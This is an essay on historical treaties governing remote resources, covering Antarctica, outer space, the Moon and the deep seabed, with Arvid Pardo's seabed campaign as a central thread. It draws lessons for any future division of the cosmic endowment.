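Governments have sometimes settled who may take resources that hardly anyone could reach yet. They did so for Antarctica in 1959, outer space in 1967 and the Moon in 1979, and they negotiated over the deep seabed, with long gaps, from 1967 to 1994. The Antarctic and outer space treaties stop countries from making new claims, and both are still in force. The Moon and seabed agreements also promised to share the proceeds, and both ran into trouble.

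| Agreement | Who pressed for it | What it did | Who has joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | The United States | Froze old claims and barred new ones | 12 countries at first, nearly 60 now |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Banned national claims | 118 countries |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Argentina, then many other developing countries | Banned ownership and promised to share benefits later | 17 countries |
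| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982, revised in 1994 | Malta, then most developing countries | Banned claims to the deep seabed and promised to share proceeds | 168 countries and the European Union, but not the United States |

### Two agreements between equals

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them. An American proposal of 1948 to govern the continent jointly had failed because most claimants refused to give up sovereignty. In 1958 President Eisenhower invited the eleven other countries with research programmes there to negotiate a treaty.

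The Antarctic Treaty left every territorial claim unchanged. No country had to recognise another's claim or renounce its own, and nothing a country did while the treaty was in force could strengthen its case, so building a base to support a claim became pointless. The treaty didn't mention mining, which looked impossible under kilometres of ice.

Interest in Antarctic oil and metals grew after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The treaty's members spent six years writing a convention to license mining and finished it in 1988. It failed a year later when Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the members banned mining. The ban has no end date, though from 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review it, and a country whose proposed change does not take effect could eventually leave. The terms became stricter as exploitation came nearer, which is encouraging, but this was an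 easy test of the treaty because the price of oil had halved in 1986 and nobody had found an Antarctic deposit worth mining.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. Neither side could be sure of landing first, so each gave up the right to claim territory that its rival might otherwise have taken. American astronauts reached the Moon 30 months after the signing and planted a flag, but the United States made no territorial claim.

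The most direct challenge came from eight countries on the equator, which declared in 1976 that they owned the stretches of geostationary orbit above them. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, stays over the same spot on Earth. Other governments ignored the declaration, and the eight countries largely dropped it.

### Pardo and the seabed

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly's First Committee to consider the ocean floor beyond national waters. He described potato-shaped metal nodules that covered about a fifth of the Pacific floor (United Nations, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). By one estimate they held enough nickel for 150,000 years. A ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 to mine and process, and would yield metal worth $40 to $100.

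Pardo thought commercial mining was imminent and feared a scramble bigger than the colonial one for Africa and Asia. The law left room for one, because a 1958 convention gave coastal states the nearby seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper if they could exploit it. A country with better technology could therefore argue that it owned more of the seabed.

He considered but rejected dividing the ocean floor among states. He called any hope that poorer coastal countries would gain from a division an "utter illusion", because advanced countries were unlikely to leave rich deposits alone when the state that owned them on paper couldn't mine them. He wanted an international agency to manage the seabed for everyone.

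The United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding moratorium on seabed mining in 1969, by 62 votes to 28 with 28 abstentions. Most countries that might soon have been able to mine voted against it. A year later the Assembly declared the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". The conference that had to turn this phrase into law opened in 1973 and took nine years. According to a 1979 UN summary record, one committee had no precedent and was writing rules "on the basis of assumptions which might prove to be wrong".

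The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea used a cut-and-choose rule to divide seabed mining sites. A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two operations. The new International Seabed Authority then chose half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Other rules made miners sell their technology to the Enterprise and limited how much they could produce. The United States voted against the convention in 1982, and several other industrial countries refused to sign.

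Pardo had warned against excessive detail twelve years earlier. Elisabeth Mann Borgese's introduction to his collected speeches, *The Common Heritage* (1975), quotes him as saying it would be "highly undesirable" to put detailed norms for mining nodules into a treaty before anyone had mined them commercially. The norms might not work in practice, and only a lengthy amendment could change them.

Metal prices fell, mining companies lost interest, and in 1994 governments rewrote the rules for seabed mining before anyone had used them. The revision dropped the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits, and promised the United States a seat on the council of the International Seabed Authority if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined. The American government signed the revision, but the Senate has never approved it.

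Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially, 59 years after Pardo's speech. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 law that lets American companies mine in international waters without the Authority's permission. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. It expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reports that another firm, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early stage of review in June. Conservation groups have sued over the certification of The Metals Company's exploration application. In *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of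 International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity accuses officials of keeping the relevant studies from the public.

The Metals Company, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration rights from the Authority in areas reserved for developing countries. The reserved half had thus gone largely to a Canadian company working with two small states, and that company may now bypass the Authority. The United States isn't breaking a treaty it ratified, but an agreement to share the seabed's wealth achieves much less if the first country to mine it never joined.

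### The campaign against the Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement applied the phrase "common heritage of mankind" to the Moon and the rest of the solar system. Its members would set up an international system to govern mining once mining was about to become feasible. The agreement fixed no shares, but the system would share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries and for countries that had helped to explore. The United States had helped negotiate the text, and the UN General Assembly approved it without a vote in December 1979.

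By then the L-5 Society, a group of about 4,000 people who hoped to live in a space colony built from lunar material, was already campaigning against the Moon Treaty in Washington. Leigh Ratiner, an experienced lobbyist, put the society's case to a House subcommittee that September (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*). According to Multinational Monitor (1980), he had represented the Kennecott Copper Corporation during the seabed negotiations. Both his critics and his allies could see that a precedent on the Moon might matter for the seabed.

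Opponents argued that no company would invest in space if an unknown agency could later decide what happened to its profits. United Technologies, a large aerospace firm, ran newspaper advertisements warning of "socializing the moon", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*. An editorial for the American Astronautical Society's newsletter criticised the agreement that August. Its writer went further in a postscript at the end of November, calling the agreement possibly "the single worst mistake in United States diplomatic history". The National Space Society has republished the postscript.

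Frank Church, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Jacob Javits, its senior Republican, wrote to the secretary of state to oppose the Moon Treaty. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980) reported that by March 1980 five members of the committee had expressed serious reservations and nobody in Congress had spoken up for it. In July the State Department's legal adviser told a Senate subcommittee that there was no chance the United States would sign before the following year. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980) called this the most important point any official made. Ronald Reagan won the election that November, and the United States never signed.

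The L-5 Society's campaign probably settled the question in Washington, but the agreement had little support among countries with rockets anyway. The Soviet Union didn't sign either, though it had no lobbyists or aerospace companies to please. The Space Studies Institute's *SSI Newsletters* (1980) noted that only France and Chile had signed by the spring of 1980.

### Owning the ore but not the Moon

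With the Moon Agreement sidelined, countries were left with the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids them to own the Moon but doesn't settle whether a company can own what it digs up there. In 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to recover space resources commercially, while denying that this was a claim of sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed its own law in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026), by Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, traces how these laws brought the subject back to the United Nations.

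An American executive order of April 2020 rejected the view of space as a global commons. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed that October, hold that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also let countries announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. The zones are meant to be temporary. But ice and steady sunlight occur together in only a few places near the Moon's south pole, so a zone around one of them might work much like a claim.

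By late October 2026, 78 countries had signed the Artemis Accords. Some of them, including Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, also belong to the Moon Agreement, so they have to maintain that the two are compatible. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022 and then left the Moon Agreement. China and Russia have signed neither and are planning their own lunar base.

A United Nations working group has discussed rules for space resources since 2021, and its work plan runs to 2027. Riordan and colleagues report that some delegations had opposed setting it up, arguing that existing law was sufficient and new rules might hinder innovation. Pardo's critics made a similar argument about the seabed in 1967. NASA had already agreed in 2020 to buy small samples of lunar soil from four companies at prices from $1 to $15,000, mainly to establish that such a sale is legal.

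Supporters of the national laws compare mining to fishing. Nobody owns the high seas, but a crew owns the fish it catches. The comparison works for a few tonnes of lunar ice but fails for anything on the scale of the cosmic endowment. Under this rule, a company that dismantled Mercury to build solar collectors would own all of them, and nothing of the planet would be left for anyone else. The ban on national claims therefore remains formally in force, but it might do nothing to prevent the kind of expansion that makes people want a division.

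### What early advocacy did to the advocates

If talking about remote resources discredits people, it should have discredited Pardo more than most. A member of the US House of Representatives had already asked why he was making "this premature proposal" and "why the rush?", and Pardo read these questions to the committee. He then told the committee that people would soon farm the oceans using dolphins as sheepdogs, and quoted an admiral who expected colonies of divers to be living nearly 500 metres down by 1975.

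The delegates took him seriously anyway. The General Assembly set up a committee within seven weeks, and a year later 62 countries co-sponsored a resolution on the seabed, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1603rd Meeting* (1968). Mann Borgese, an ally of Pardo who may flatter him, writes that few speeches in the General Assembly had prompted so much activity. Robertson, in *The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, points out that the idea of a new conference had several sources. A main one was the American government, which had begun considering it more than a year before the speech. Pardo had the advantage of raising a strange subject just as powerful people were beginning to think about it.

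According to Mann Borgese, he wanted to replace the whole law of the sea but proposed only a discussion of the seabed, because delegates had told him privately that the great powers would block anything larger. AI Futures Project made a similar choice when it moved its galaxy auctions into a supplement.

Pardo's experience offers some evidence on whether a grand proposal discredits a more urgent one. In 1967 he also warned the United Nations about chemical and biological weapons. Strong opposition forced him to withdraw his resolution on them, but other countries took up the subject the next year, and their efforts led to the treaty banning biological weapons. His ideas about the seabed evidently didn't discredit the subject for others, though one ambassador's experience can't settle the question.

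Pardo lost his position after a new government with different priorities came to power in Malta in 1971, and he wasn't in the Maltese delegation when the conference he had helped to start opened in December 1973. Domestic politics seems to explain this better than ridicule does. His mistaken forecasts did more harm to the convention than to him, because it was burdened for twelve years with rules for an industry that didn't exist.

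The L-5 Society's success suggests that officials will sometimes listen to people with far-fetched plans. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* described the dispute over the Moon as odd, since neither superpower seemed likely to return soon. Yet would-be space colonists got a hearing in Congress and won. They had a skilled lobbyist, and large companies wanted the same result. Advocates of sharing galaxies may be hindered less by their subject than by the lack of anyone who would profit from their proposal.

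These cases make early advocates look more successful than they were as a group, because people remember Pardo for the treaty that followed his speech. An ambassador whose proposal failed in committee in 1967 wouldn't appear in this comparison.

### Did the talks set off a rush for the sea?

While governments negotiated about the oceans, coastal states claimed exclusive economic zones, which give a country control of the fish, oil and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. These zones now cover more than a third of the ocean. Critics of early negotiation can cite them as evidence that the talks started a race to claim resources.

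Sun (2025) traces the claims back to 1945, when President Truman claimed the resources of the American continental shelf and other countries copied him. Chile and Peru claimed waters out to 200 miles in 1947, and Ecuador joined them in a 1952 declaration, according to Nandan's *The Exclusive Economic Zone*. Fishing fleets from distant countries were emptying coastal waters, and offshore oil was becoming valuable. Several North Sea countries had agreed how to divide much of its seabed before Pardo spoke.

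But the timing of the later claims suggests that the talks accelerated them. At the conference's 1974 session in Caracas, about 100 countries spoke in favour of 200-mile zones. The Canadian Museum of History's *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* calls the draft rules from that session "the catalyst for unilateral action". Between 1976 and 1979, governments made 59 claims to exclusive economic zones and 60 concerning their territorial seas. The United States signed a 200-mile fishing zone into law in April 1976, six years before the convention was ready.

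Once most countries supported a draft, every government could see that nobody would seriously oppose its claim, so there was no reason to wait. American officials had predicted something similar in 1969, when they argued that a moratorium on the international seabed would encourage countries to extend their national waters to escape it.

Pardo complained bitterly about the results and suggested that the seabed committee rename itself the "Committee for the first partition of ocean space in the interests of coastal states". Yet he had proposed a single 200-mile limit in 1971, because he thought claims of this size were inevitable and wanted a clear line to stop them from growing. He was largely right that a clear line would restrain them. Some Latin American countries had claimed full sovereignty out to 200 miles, but the convention limited territorial seas to 12 miles and kept the rest open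 to other countries' ships. The talks probably led countries to make earlier and more similar claims, and kept some from claiming more.

The race for influence in Antarctica was milder. Only countries that do substantial research there, for example by running a scientific station, can vote on how to govern the continent. The number of countries with a vote rose from 14 in mid-1982, when negotiations on mining began, to 26 by the end of 1990, including Brazil, India and China. A vote on future mining was a good reason to build a station, though not all of the new voters came for the minerals. If countries are going to compete for influence over a division, rewarding them for doing science is a fairly harmless way to channel that competition.

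Neither space treaty seems to have provoked much of a rush to claim resources. The equatorial countries' declaration was a response to satellites already in orbit, and the national mining laws came more than three decades after the Moon Agreement. A coastal state in 1976 could send a patrol boat to enforce its claim the next day, but nobody could do that on the Moon. Talk of dividing galaxies is therefore unlikely to start a rush while rockets remain slow and expensive, but the risk would rise quickly once someone could land a self-copying factory.

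### Why freezing claims seems to have worked better

These four cases are weak evidence that governments should freeze claims and leave sharing for later, because the pattern could easily be luck. If two of the four agreements were bound to do well and two badly, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two successes were the two agreements that only stopped claims.

The balance of power better explains why freezes held up better than sharing agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other in Antarctica and on the Moon, so both gained from a rule that bound them both. In the negotiations over the seabed and the Moon Agreement, countries without the technology were asking countries with it to share. That fits the 80/20 example, in which a rival has something to offer only while it might still win. Bolivia had no chance of reaching the seabed nodules before the United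 States. A sharing agreement between equals might have lasted, and a freeze that bound only the strong might have failed.

It also matters who loses from a settlement, and how soon. A government lost nothing that year by giving up the right to claim Antarctica. Sharing the proceeds of seabed mining would have taken money from a few companies, which knew they would lose it and hired people like Ratiner to oppose the plan. Most of the billions of people who stood to gain had never heard of nodules.

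Vague agreements also survive more easily than precise ones. The Outer Space Treaty has 118 members partly because a country that wants to mine the Moon and a country that objects can both claim to follow it. The original seabed rules were so detailed that anyone who disliked them could see exactly what to reject. An agreement dividing the cosmic endowment would be more like the seabed rules if it had to specify who gets what.

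Some agreements to share resources have done well. Under a treaty signed in 1920, Norway governs the Arctic islands of Svalbard but must let citizens of every member country mine and fish there on equal terms. A Russian company was still mining coal there more than a century later. In 1988 the International Telecommunication Union reserved at least one position in geostationary orbit, in certain radio bands, for each of its members, including those that had never launched a satellite. Most other positions still go to whoever applies first. Even the revised seabed regime has more members than the Outer Space Treaty, although many countries joined for the economic zones and navigation rights that came with it.

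The North Sea may be the best precedent for a division. Britain and Norway split their part of it along a line midway between their coasts in March 1965, when neither knew where the oil was. Britain could have argued that Norway's share ended at a deep trench near the Norwegian shore. It kept to the agreement even after drillers found the giant Ekofisk field on Norway's side, not far from the line, four years later. West Germany, which had not accepted the midway rule in its dealings with Denmark and the Netherlands, took the question to the International Court of Justice, won in 1969 and got a larger share.

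The 200-mile zones are a division as well, and the rule behind them is hard to manipulate, since a country can't do much to lengthen its coast. A group of small Pacific island countries has earned roughly $500 million a year by selling foreign fleets the right to catch tuna in their waters, although Pardo expected weak states to get nothing from such a share. The rule was far from fair, since landlocked countries received no zone while France and Britain gained enormous areas around distant islands. It also hasn't restrained China, which rejected a 2016 ruling that its claims in the South China Sea had no legal basis where they exceeded the convention's limits.

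People who want to divide the cosmic endowment may find it useful to distinguish shares that follow a simple fixed rule from proceeds that a new institution has to collect and hand out. The fixed shares have mostly lasted, but the Seabed Authority has never had any mining royalties to distribute.

### How far the comparison goes

None of these resources was worth much when governments gave up their claims, and some still aren't. In November 2026 the American government awarded its first leases to explore for deep-sea minerals in its own waters. Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, an area nearly the size of Greece. That is about 19 cents an acre. A government that breaks a promise over resources worth so little risks its reputation for a small gain, but a government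 that could take most of the reachable galaxies might not care about its reputation.

Power also shifted slowly. The United States remained the strongest country through the fifteen years between Pardo's speech and the convention and the twelve more before the revision. If one country's economy instead doubled every year while its rivals' did not grow, it would be about 33,000 times larger after 15 years and 134 million times larger after 27. Governments could repair the seabed rules in 1994 because nobody had used them, but there might be no time for a second attempt once the first probes leave for other stars.

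Breaches of a division of the cosmos would also be harder to notice, because nobody could inspect a probe that had already left the solar system. Antarctic Treaty members, by contrast, can inspect one another's stations, and a seabed mining ship is visible from orbit.

The parties to these agreements were all states, except for the European Union, which joined the Law of the Sea Convention. A religion or a moral theory has no territory, no ambassador and no obvious person to sign for it. The closest thing to a value system in these cases is the environmental movement in Antarctica. Greenpeace wanted the continent to become a "world park" and ran its own base there from 1987 to 1992, but it had no vote. The mining ban gave Greenpeace most of what it wanted, but only because Australia and France had been persuaded to ask for the ban. People whose values no government shared would have had no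 one to represent them in the negotiations.
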